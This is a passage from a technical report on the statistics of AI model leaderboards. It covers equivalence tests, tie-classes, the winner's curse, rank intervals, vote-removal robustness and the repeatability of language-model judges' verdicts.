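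In 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the decorated one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. Under a prompt that told the judge to put correctness first, Claude chose the plain answer in only 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79.0%. All their other verdicts were ties. Claude returned a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs, and the human labels supported about 5 of those ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time. When one answer was wrong, the judges still picked the correct one in at least 93% of cases.

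A judge told to put correctness first has arguably followed its instructions when it ties two correct answers. The ties are errors only if the ranking is supposed to reward complete reasoning, which the publisher has to decide before writing the prompt. Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost differences with a two-step method. One call to the judge strips out the decoration and records how well each answer supports its conclusion, and a second call compares the records. This costs more than five times as much as a single call, and the first step may already do part of the judging. The test pairs came partly from templates, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary answers.

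Evaluators also create ties when they combine verdicts. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare research proposals from four models, and showed it each pair in both orders because judges can favour an answer for its position. In 250 of 1,200 comparisons, the winner changed with the order or at least one of the two verdicts was a tie. The published ranking excludes these cases and places GPT-5.2 first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Counting the 250 cases as ties gives the same order.

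The top two models stay ahead of the bottom two however the unstable cases are treated, but the order within each half could change. GPT-5.2 won 90 stable comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lost 38, and the other 72 were unstable. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had won all 72, it would lead 110 to 90, though that is unlikely.

### Testing for equivalence

Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they are equal. An equivalence test therefore assumes that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, and the two models count as equivalent only if the data contradict this assumption.

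The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 3 points, one test must reject a true gap of +3 or more, and the other must reject a true gap of −3 or less, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject when, and only when, the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses one end of it and leaves 5% beyond that end.

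Suppose A leads B by 0.5 points. If the standard error of the gap is 1, the 90% interval is 0.5 ± 1.645, or −1.1 to 2.1, and A and B are equivalent at this margin. If the standard error is 3, the interval is −4.4 to 5.4, and the comparison is unresolved rather than equivalent, because A could be five points better or four points worse.

A pair can also be both resolved and equivalent. Suppose A leads by 2 points with a standard error of 0.5. The gap is four standard errors from zero, and its 90% interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8. A is better, but by an amount that the publisher has declared unimportant. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) provides a borderline case, comparing a small audio model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the gap was 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but lies within the chosen margin of 0.25. A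 publisher who runs both tests should decide beforehand how to report such a pair.

Whether two models count as tied can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of variants of one language-model design by their loss, a measure of prediction error. Five of the pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the results could therefore set it to get the conclusion they want.

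Some reasons for choosing a margin are better than others. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points to test whether eight models in one group are equivalent, because this group differs from another by 30 to 48 points. That is a weaker reason, since someone choosing among the eight might care about a 4-point difference however far away the other group is. Both papers report results at two other margins, so readers can apply their own standard.

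Even without a margin fixed in advance, the data can rule out large gaps. In the example with a standard error of 1, they rule out gaps larger than about 2.1 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as exclusion bounds, not declarations of equivalence, because nobody has argued that a gap of that size would be unimportant. The MDE cannot replace such a bound. For one result, the MDE was 0.144 standard deviations, but the data excluded only effects of 0.174 or more.

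Equivalence is expensive to demonstrate. The earlier example of 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of 48 points, has a standard error of 2.1. Its 90% interval is 7 points wide and cannot fit between −3 and +3 whatever the result. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true gap is exactly zero, the evaluator needs

$$N = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.28) \times SD}{\text{margin}}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.93 \times 48}{3}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}200$$

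prompts. The second constant is 1.28, not the 0.84 used for detecting a difference, because the measured gap can now miss on either side.

If the true gap is 1 point, it is only 2 points below the margin, and the number of questions needed rises to about 3,600. If the true gap is 2 points, the number is about 14,000. It grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin (*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, 2026). As with detecting a difference, the number is smallest for models that mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, because their paired differences vary least.

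Tie verdicts also reduce the spread, so judges that tie too readily are a problem here as well. A candidate with 250 wins and 250 losses has a win rate of 50%, give or take 3.7 points at 90% confidence. With 10 wins, 480 ties and 10 losses, the win rate is still 50%, but the uncertainty falls to 0.7 points, and the pair passes an equivalence test with a 3-point margin.

Zhao and colleagues weakened the supporting evidence for one answer in each of 100 pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the better answer every time with the simple prompt, but tied 98% of the comparisons with the strictest one. The strictest prompt therefore gives the better answers a win rate of 51%, with a 90% interval of roughly 50% to 52%, and the better and worse answers would count as equivalent by the same 3-point standard. Before claiming equivalence, a publisher should check that the judge, with the prompt used, can detect the kind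 of differences that matter.

### Why ties do not sort models into groups

Suppose candidates A, B and C score 74, 71 and 68, and the gap between each pair has a standard error of 2 points. A leads B by 1.5 standard errors, which is less than 1.96, so that pair is unresolved. The same holds for B and C. But A leads C by 6 points, or 3 standard errors, so that pair is resolved.

Unlike equality, being unresolved is not transitive. A and B can be unresolved, and so can B and C, while A and C are resolved, because small gaps add up. Equivalence within a margin is not transitive either. If A is truly 2 points better than B and B is 2 points better than C, each neighbouring pair is within a 3-point margin, but A and C are 4 points apart. A publisher therefore has to test every pair in a group before calling the whole group equivalent.

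A, B and C can't be divided into non-overlapping tie-classes that fit all three results, because B is tied with both A and C, but A and C aren't tied with each other. The table shows the output of five rules. Two of them come from well-known rankings, WMT (a yearly machine-translation contest) and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

| Rule | A (74) | B (71) | C (68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each candidate with the leader of the tier | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
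| Link unresolved neighbours in a chain | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Give unresolved pairs a shared letter | a | a, b | b |
| Cut only where everything above beats everything below (WMT) | Cluster 1 | Cluster 1 | Cluster 1 |
| Rank = 1 + number of significantly better candidates (Arena until 2025) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The leader rule works down the list. B joins A's tier because the two are unresolved, and C starts a new tier because A beats it. This puts a boundary between B and C, even though they are also unresolved. Working up from the bottom would instead group B with C and leave A alone. Adding a candidate can also change how the existing ones are grouped. If candidate D enters with 77 points, and its gaps have the same standard error, the tiers become D and A, then B and C, which separates A from B without new data on either.

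Chaining never separates unresolved neighbours, but it puts A and C in the same tier even though the data establish their order. This problem gets worse as the list grows. Thirty candidates spaced one point apart would form a single tier, with 29 points between the top and the bottom.

Letter groups, which are common in agricultural research, show all three pairs correctly. Two candidates share a letter exactly when their order is unresolved. However, B has no single place in the list, and a long ranking may need many letters. Readers may also think a shared letter means that two candidates are equal, so the caption needs a note that it means only that their order is unresolved.

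### WMT's clusters

WMT has human annotators score translations, but its grouping rule would work just as well with language models as judges. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) sort the systems by mean score and compare pairs with a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, at the 5% level. Each system gets a rank range, which starts at its own row and extends up and down until it reaches a significantly different system. They then divide the list into as many clusters as possible without letting rank ranges from different clusters overlap.

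In the example, A's range is 1–2, B's is 1–3 and C's is 2–3. The ranges overlap, so all three form one cluster, as they do under the chain rule. When every gap has the same standard error, the two rules always give the same groups, because if two neighbours are resolved, so is every wider gap across that boundary.

The rules can produce different tie-classes when some pairs are easier to separate than others. Suppose A scores 71.5, B 71 and C 68, and B and C are so similar that the gap between them has a standard error of 1, while the other gaps still have a standard error of 2. The chain breaks between B and C because their gap is 3 standard errors, but WMT's rule makes no cut there because A's lead over C is only 1.75 standard errors.

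Something similar happened in the English-to-Ukrainian results for 2025. Yolu, in row 13, differs significantly from Mistral Medium, in row 14, but Claude 4, in row 12, does not differ significantly from Mistral Medium, so the rule makes no cut there. Applied as stated, the rule yields only four clusters for 19 systems, and one cluster contains 13 systems with scores from 88.4 down to 84.0. Many pairs within that cluster differ significantly, but a reader who sees only the clusters can't tell. The rule separates systems better when their scores differ widely. In the English-to-Icelandic results, where scores ran from 87.5 to 10.5, it divides 19 systems into 14 clusters.

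A WMT cluster boundary is strong evidence of an order, but it does not guarantee that every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. In the 2025 version, a system's rank range stops at the first significant difference and does not account for systems further away. In the Ukrainian table, GemTrans (row 5) has the range 4–5 because it differs significantly from GPT-4.1 (row 6). The human translation (row 7) has the range 5–8, so it does not differ significantly from GemTrans. These two are in the same cluster, but when standard errors vary, a boundary could separate two systems that do not differ significantly.

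The number of clusters also depends on how precisely the annotators measure quality. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) rescored eight systems that WMT's annotations had divided into two clusters, one of which contained seven systems. A second round of annotation with the same type of scoring produced six clusters, and a new scoring method produced seven. A large tie-class may therefore mean only that the measurement was coarse.

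### Arena's ranks

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval for each model's rating. Until late 2025, a model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay wholly above its own. In the example of A, B and C, each gap between scores has a standard error of 2. If the scores are independent, each score has a standard error of 1.41, and its interval extends 2.8 points either way. A's interval starts at 71.2, just above the top of C's at 70.8. A and B therefore share first place and C is second, which suggests that B is better than C.

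Models often shared ranks under this rule. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of Arena's table from June 2025, has four models in third place, with ratings of 1428, 1428, 1424 and 1422.

A less obvious flaw is that a model can rank higher because its rating is less precise. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's open-source ranking code, includes ratings and intervals for ten models from data released in July 2025. The old rule gives these models ranks of 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6. The May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 1074.8, ranks second, while DeepSeek R1, rated 1074.5, ranks third. The preview ranks higher because its interval is wider, not because its rating is 0.3 points higher. Its interval extends about 10 points either way, against 7 for DeepSeek, so it overlaps the interval of one more of the models above them.

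Arena announced a new display in a post dated 14 November 2025. Each model now has a unique "raw rank" based on its rating, and a "rank spread" from its best possible rank to its worst. The best rank uses the old formula. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper bounds exceed the model's lower bound. A, B and C would have raw ranks of 1, 2 and 3, and spreads of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Arena promises in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* to log every change of method, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* entries from late April to 26 October 2026 record no further change to the rank rule.

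With the new display, a wide interval no longer improves a model's headline rank, but the most prominent column is again a strict ordering. In Cherry AI's *モデルランキング* (2026), a Japanese-language copy of the table from March 2026, the first four models had raw ranks of 1 to 4. Each had a spread that started at 1, so the old rule would have put all four in first place.

Arena also states that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition A and C are tied, because both spreads include rank 2, even though A's interval lies wholly above C's. Comparing the intervals directly avoids this mistake, but it is still stricter than testing the difference. With equal and independent errors, two 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2.77 standard errors of the difference. If A had led C by 5 points instead of 6, an ordinary test would still have distinguished them, but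 Arena's old rule would have put all three candidates in first place.

### Thirty coding agents

SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 real software issues, and a program checks whether each proposed fix works. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used a paired test to compare the top thirty entries, counting only the issues that one agent in a pair solved and the other did not. It used the results available in July 2026, but the entries date from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little information about current models.

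The test resolved none of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Their median gap was one issue, and their smallest p-value was 0.545. Entries up to five places apart were also unresolved. But the test did resolve 194 of the 435 possible pairs, or 41 after Holm's correction for multiple testing. The chain rule and WMT's rule would both put all thirty entries in one class and discard those results.

Liu and colleagues used the leader rule, which produced three tiers: 8 entries that solved 382 to 396 issues, 12 that solved 362 to 378, and 10 that solved 352 to 359. With Holm's correction, there are two tiers, of 19 and 11 entries. Requiring a new entry to be unresolved against every member of a tier, not just its leader, gave the same groups with and without the correction.

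The tiers still separate entries that cannot be ordered from the data. The eighth agent, last in the first tier, and the ninth, first in the second, differ by four issues. The p-value for this difference, as for every pair of neighbours in the table, is at least 0.545. The difference between the leaders of the two tiers is statistically distinguishable, but it would be a mistake to tell a buyer that the ninth agent is worse than the eighth.

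Liu and colleagues warn that sharing a tier does not establish equivalence, since they set no margin. At a margin of 3 percentage points, chosen purely for illustration, the first tier contains at least one equivalent pair but is not an equivalence class. The top two agents each solved 396 issues, and exactly one of them succeeded on 36 issues. The standard error of the gap is √36 / 500, or 1.2 points, and the 90% interval is about −2 to 2 points, which is within the margin. The first and last agents in the tier are 14 issues, or 2.8 points, apart. Even if the weaker agent solved nothing that the stronger one missed, the interval for their gap would extend past 3 points. Each agent has only one run on record, so none of these calculations includes variation between runs.

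A larger or more varied benchmark can separate neighbours in the ranking. On SWE-bench's full Test set, with 2,294 issues and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. When Liu and colleagues dropped the issues that all or none of the top twenty had solved, the spread of scores among the thirty entries more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still separated no neighbours, because a paired test ignores issues on which two agents agree. Separating a typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 issues like the current ones.

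### Ties after a short test

Some evaluation methods stop early to save money and report a tie for any pair of models whose order is still uncertain. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) presents one that selects the most informative test items for each model as it goes and reports a tie when its confidence in the order of a pair is below 95%. The researchers tested it on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, ranking four models at a time with about 2% of the items. They compared its ties with the pairs that remained unresolved on the full datasets.

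On average, the method reported 51% of pairs as ties, while only 26% were unresolved on the full data. It caught nearly all of those unresolved pairs (recall 0.94), but fewer than half of the ties it reported were ties on the full data (precision 0.45). Calling every pair a tie would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.26. When the method ordered a pair, the order was correct 99% of the time. In the one combination that used a language model as the judge, the method reported 79% of pairs as ties, against 47% on the full data. Its precision there was 0.52, its recall was 0.91, and 98% of the pairs it ordered were in the correct order.

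These results support the method for someone who wants a short test and will act only on the orderings it reports, but they are a poor basis for treating the remaining models as interchangeable. On one dataset, which tests finding personal information in text, the method reported 61% of pairs as ties when only 7% were unresolved on the full data. Balkır and colleagues did not test for equivalence on the full data either, so even the correctly reported ties are only pairs that the longer test also left unresolved.

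## When can one model be called the best?

Calling a model the best means comparing it with every other model in the ranking. Evaluators usually choose which model to call the best after seeing the scores, by taking whichever came first. This biases the winner's score upwards (the "winner's curse"), because a model is more likely to come first when the questions happen to suit it.

### Ten equally good models

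Suppose ten models would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and an evaluator tests them on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winner scores about 73.2%. It beats the runner-up by 1.1 points on average. A second test with new questions would produce the same winner one time in ten.

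If ten models are equally good, the usual 95% confidence interval for the winner contains its true score only about 78% of the time. Each model's interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true score. The winner's interval is the highest, so it contains the true score only if none of the ten lies above it, which has a probability of 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. An ordinary pairwise test is also misleading if the evaluator picks the pair after seeing the scores. The gap between first and last place among these equal models averages 2.2 standard errors of a difference, which is large enough to pass the test.

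The bias grows with the number of models. With a hundred equal models, the winner would score about 5.1 points too high, compared with 3.2 for ten. The bias shrinks when models tend to succeed on the same questions, because an easy set of questions then raises all the scores together. With a correlation of 0.5, the bias for ten models falls to 2.2 points.

### Multiple Comparisons with the Best

Multiple Comparisons with the Best (MCB), which the statistician Jason Hsu developed in the early 1980s, returns a set of models that could each be the true best. Horrace and Schmidt (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons with the Best, with Economic Applications*, describe the simplest version, for independent scores with equal standard errors:

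1. Calculate the standard error of the difference between two scores.
2. Multiply it by a critical value that depends on the number of models. For 95% confidence this is 1.96 for two models, 2.44 for five, 2.81 for fifteen and 3.29 for a hundred. The result is an allowance, *h*.
3. Keep every model whose score is within *h* of the top score.

Suppose five models score 76, 74, 72, 70 and 66, and the gap between any two has a standard error of 2 points. Then *h* is 2.44 × 2 = 4.9 points, and the set contains the first three models.

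The method does not require knowing which model is truly the best. The critical value is large enough that, in at least 95% of evaluations, no rival outscores the true best model by more than *h*. In those evaluations, the true best model is within *h* of the top score, so it stays in the set.

A single model remains only if it leads the runner-up by at least *h*, which is about 2.7 standard errors for ten models. One comparison planned in advance requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors, and a Bonferroni correction over all 45 pairs requires 3.26. First place is therefore harder to support than a single pairwise win, but easier than a full strict ordering.

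MCB also gives bounds on how far each model is from the best. In the example, the leader is at most 2.9 points worse than the true best model, and the last model is between 1.1 and 14.9 points worse. The 95% confidence level applies to all these bounds together. A buyer who considers 3 points unimportant can therefore safely choose the leader, even though two other models might be better.

The sets are often larger than they need to be. Horrace and Schmidt cite simulations in which MCB statements made with 90% confidence were often correct more than 99% of the time.

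AI models usually answer the same prompts, so their scores are correlated and the simple version does not fit. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap instead. A bootstrap repeatedly draws prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the results each time. The paired version keeps all the models' scores on each drawn prompt together, which preserves the correlation.

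On data modelled on six tasks from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the reported winner was the true best in 0% to 58% of resamples, depending on the task. MCB's sets contained the true best at least 95% of the time, but they held between 8 and 35 models. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a set of all the models would always contain the best one. These sets are useful for ruling models out, but they don't justify naming a winner. Some may consist largely of near-duplicates, because developers submitted many close variants of the same models to that leaderboard.

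### Rank intervals for one task and for many

A rank interval gives the range of positions that a model could hold, whether or not it is near the top. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build one for each model by testing it against every other model on the same questions. In a ranking of *M* models,

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{number of models significantly better}$$

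$$\text{worst rank} = M - \text{number of models significantly worse}$$

The earlier candidates A, B and C get rank intervals of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, the same as Arena's rank spreads. Unlike Arena, Neuhof and Benjamini test paired differences, and they apply Holm's correction to each model's comparisons.

The 95% guarantee applies to each model separately, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that this is not enough for claims about a model chosen for its rank. If the evaluator looks at ten intervals and reports the one that puts a model at rank 1, the winner's curse returns. A claim about the winner needs either MCB or rank intervals that have a 95% probability of all being correct at once.

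A popular shortcut is to bootstrap the prompts, rank the models in each resample and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these intervals were correct only 66% of the time when some models were tied, against 98% for the intervals based on tests. If three models are tied for first, a correct interval for each must include ranks 1 to 3. But the bootstrap starts from scores in which chance has already separated the tied models, so it tends to reproduce that order.

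Checking ranks repeatedly causes further errors. *Rank Confidence Sequences* simulated six tied models and found that standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs when checked 200 times instead of once. The paper's alternative method starts with every possible ordering, including ties (13 orderings for three models), and permanently discards those that the data contradict. It reports only what is true in all the remaining orderings. This can support a weaker claim, such as "in the top three", when first place is still uncertain.

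All these intervals describe the task the evaluator tested. Neuhof and Benjamini also construct a prediction interval for a model's rank on a new, similar task. They collect the model's rank intervals from many tasks, sort the lower and upper ends separately, and discard the lowest lower ends and the highest upper ends. In an example with 44 models and 51 datasets, they use the 13th-lowest lower end and the 39th-lowest upper end. These settings guarantee only 45% coverage on a new dataset, and a stronger guarantee would require wider intervals.

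Adding questions narrows the rank interval for a single task, but adding tasks does not narrow the prediction interval in the same way, because that interval reflects real differences between tasks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini) found that rankings on MMLU varied substantially between subjects. A model can therefore have the best average by a secure margin and still be unlikely to rank first on the next subject.

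### Correcting the winner's score

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish a report called RULER alongside the raw ranking. The report gives each model an adjusted score and a rank interval, and groups the models into tiers.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues on which Liu and colleagues compared thirty agents. Xu and colleagues analysed 173 entries from February 2026. They drew 268 tasks at random 5,000 times, each time ranking all the entries on those tasks and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to allow for the smaller number of tasks. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks reduces the ordinary bootstrap's problem with ties, because chance gaps in the original scores matter less when each resample is noisier.

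Correcting for the estimated winner's curse lowers the two tied leaders by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%, and the third-place entry by 0.6 points, from 78.8% to 78.2%. This shrinks the leaders' margin from 0.4 points to 0.1. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%.

Both leaders have a rank interval of 1–6. RULER's intervals cover 80% of the resampled ranks by default, so they are narrower than the 95% intervals many readers would expect. RULER builds tiers from these intervals by working down the list and adding entries to a tier as long as all their intervals share at least one position. The top tier has 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place. With 95% intervals the tier grows to 24 entries, and with 99% intervals to 29.

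Like WMT's clusters, these tiers can hide resolved pairs, such as A and C in the earlier example, so a publisher who uses them should also list those pairs.

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks. The winner's score fell by more than one point on seven of them, and several models shared the top tier on twelve. The table shows five of the 14, including two where language models judge the answers (AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench).

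| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted top score | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two largest corrections are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the bias, like halving the MDE, takes about four times as many tasks.

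To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it reduced the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21 but the typical error only from 1.97 to 1.55, because it doesn't remove the random error in any particular winner's score.

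The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a record is convincing only if its lead is larger than the estimated bias. That is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough to establish a winner. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the gap between the two leading agents had a standard error of 1.2 points, so a lead of 0.9 points would be less than one standard error.

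### Removing a few votes

Another way to test a first-place ranking is to find how little data needs to be removed to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for several rankings based on the Bradley-Terry model in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. For two closely ranked models, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search may miss some.

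Removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) from Chatbot Arena data changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. The new leader had lost both of those votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-Bench, with votes from human experts, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). When language models were the judges, the shares were 0.018% for Chatbot Arena prompts and 1.67% for MT-Bench. Neither human nor language-model judges consistently produced more fragile rankings.

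Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's carefully written questions and expert annotators explain its robustness. The top model may also have been further ahead, since the data covered only six models, and small leads are the easiest to reverse.

The percentages also depend on the number of votes. Suppose A beats B by 5,100 votes to 4,900, a lead of two standard errors. Removing 201 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is 501,000 to 499,000, and removing 0.2% of the votes is enough. By this arithmetic, the difference in size between the two datasets accounts for only about a factor of four in the required percentage, while the actual percentages differ by a factor of nearly 800.

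A confidence interval describes how much the result would vary if voters and prompts were drawn at random again. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample, and it narrows as more votes come in. The removal test shows how much the result depends on particular votes and identifies them, so that someone can check whether they are mistakes, spam or reasonable opinions. Huang and colleagues found rankings in which Arena's confidence intervals supported a single leader, but that model was no longer the sole leader after a small fraction of the votes was removed.

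The test looks for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so a reversal does not mean that the ranking is probably wrong. Huang and colleagues' conference slides cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. In a contest between two models with more than 40,000 votes, a lead of two standard errors always fails that rule. Whether this should count as a failure depends on how trustworthy the votes are. If 1% of them might come from bots or careless users who favour one model, a large sample offers little protection. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

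### Private variants

MCB and RULER correct for picking a winner from the models in the data, but they cannot correct for a developer's earlier choice among models whose results only the developer has seen.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in early 2025, before releasing Llama 4. The conference version adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Google had ten private variants between January and March. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

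Testing many variants helps a developer find one that people really do prefer, which is a legitimate use of an evaluation, but it also favours variants that were lucky in their votes. To isolate the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained those places without improving the model.

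Arena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the scores do not show a difference in quality. That is correct, but it does not address the concern that developers can select a variant that scored higher by chance. If all 27 variants had been identical and their scores as imprecise as those of the two copies, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average. Its published interval would have been as narrow as if the developer had tested only one variant.

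Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena points out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive after release.

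New votes are the right remedy because they come after the choice and are unaffected by it. But if the old votes stay in the average, the bias shrinks only gradually. An 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would still be 5.5 points after another 3,000. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias at once. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason.

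Since 18 September 2025, Arena has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, until it receives enough new votes. Arena originally planned to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously but doesn't specify how many votes are needed. For scores published before release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one tested. This condition was already in the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

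Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the results of every private variant and to set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three per developer at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current policy explicitly allows several variants, limited only by its system's capacity, and it shares their results privately with the developer. A reader who sees a new model in first place still cannot find out how many unpublished variants the developer chose it from.

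## How much does a ranking change when the evaluation is repeated?

Most published rankings come from a single evaluation, so readers can't tell how much the order would change in a second one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter reported whether the evaluation was run more than once.

In September 2026, Ayyagari measured how much rankings by language-model judges change when the judging is repeated. The ten candidate models came from the Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families. Ayyagari generated their answers once and saved them, so any change between runs had to come from the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same answers ten times on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Ayyagari stopped Sonnet 4.6's AlpacaEval 2 run early to limit costs and left it out of the results.

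The verdicts changed even though the judges' temperature was zero, a setting that many evaluators expect to make verdicts repeatable. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next word. But cloud services process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change how the calculations round. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the reply. Ayyagari considers this a likely cause of the changes but did not test it.

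### How often verdicts change

The flip rate for an item (one candidate's answer to one prompt) is the share of pairs of runs in which the two verdicts differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the judge prefers the candidate in seven runs and the baseline in three, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, and the flip rate is 47%. A change between a win and a tie also counts as a flip. The table shows each judge's flip rate, averaged over all items.

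| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

Judges score each MT-Bench answer separately, so a flip there is a change in which of two candidates scores higher on a prompt, including a change to or from a tie. The MT-Bench column covers only the first part of each two-part prompt. Ayyagari's judges saw the second part without the first, and their scores for it were less stable.

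Most verdicts stay the same when the evaluation is repeated. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard items. On the other 12.5%, its verdict changed at least once, and 39.6% of the pairs of runs differed. Multiplying these two figures gives the overall flip rate of 4.9%. On both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, every judge had a flip rate between 34% and 40% on the items where its verdict changed, so judges differ mainly in how many such items they have. The share of these items can rise but not fall as runs are added, so it is comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

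Haiku's near-perfect consistency may be partly due to caching, in which a service stores a reply and returns it when the same request arrives again. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeats initially returned a stored reply, which would have made any judge look almost perfectly consistent. Ayyagari did not disable caching. Haiku's verdicts occasionally changed, so not every reply was cached, but the true flip rates could be higher for all four judges.

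All four also ran on Google's cloud platform, and other set-ups give different rates. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare two closely matched models on 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. Rerunning the judge at temperature zero changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Close matches produce more flips, and each outcome combined two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found average flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% for two smaller OpenAI judges at their default temperature of 1. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. These rates are the share of verdicts that differed from the majority, so a seven-to-three split has a flip rate of 30%, even though two verdicts picked at random from it would disagree 47% of the time.

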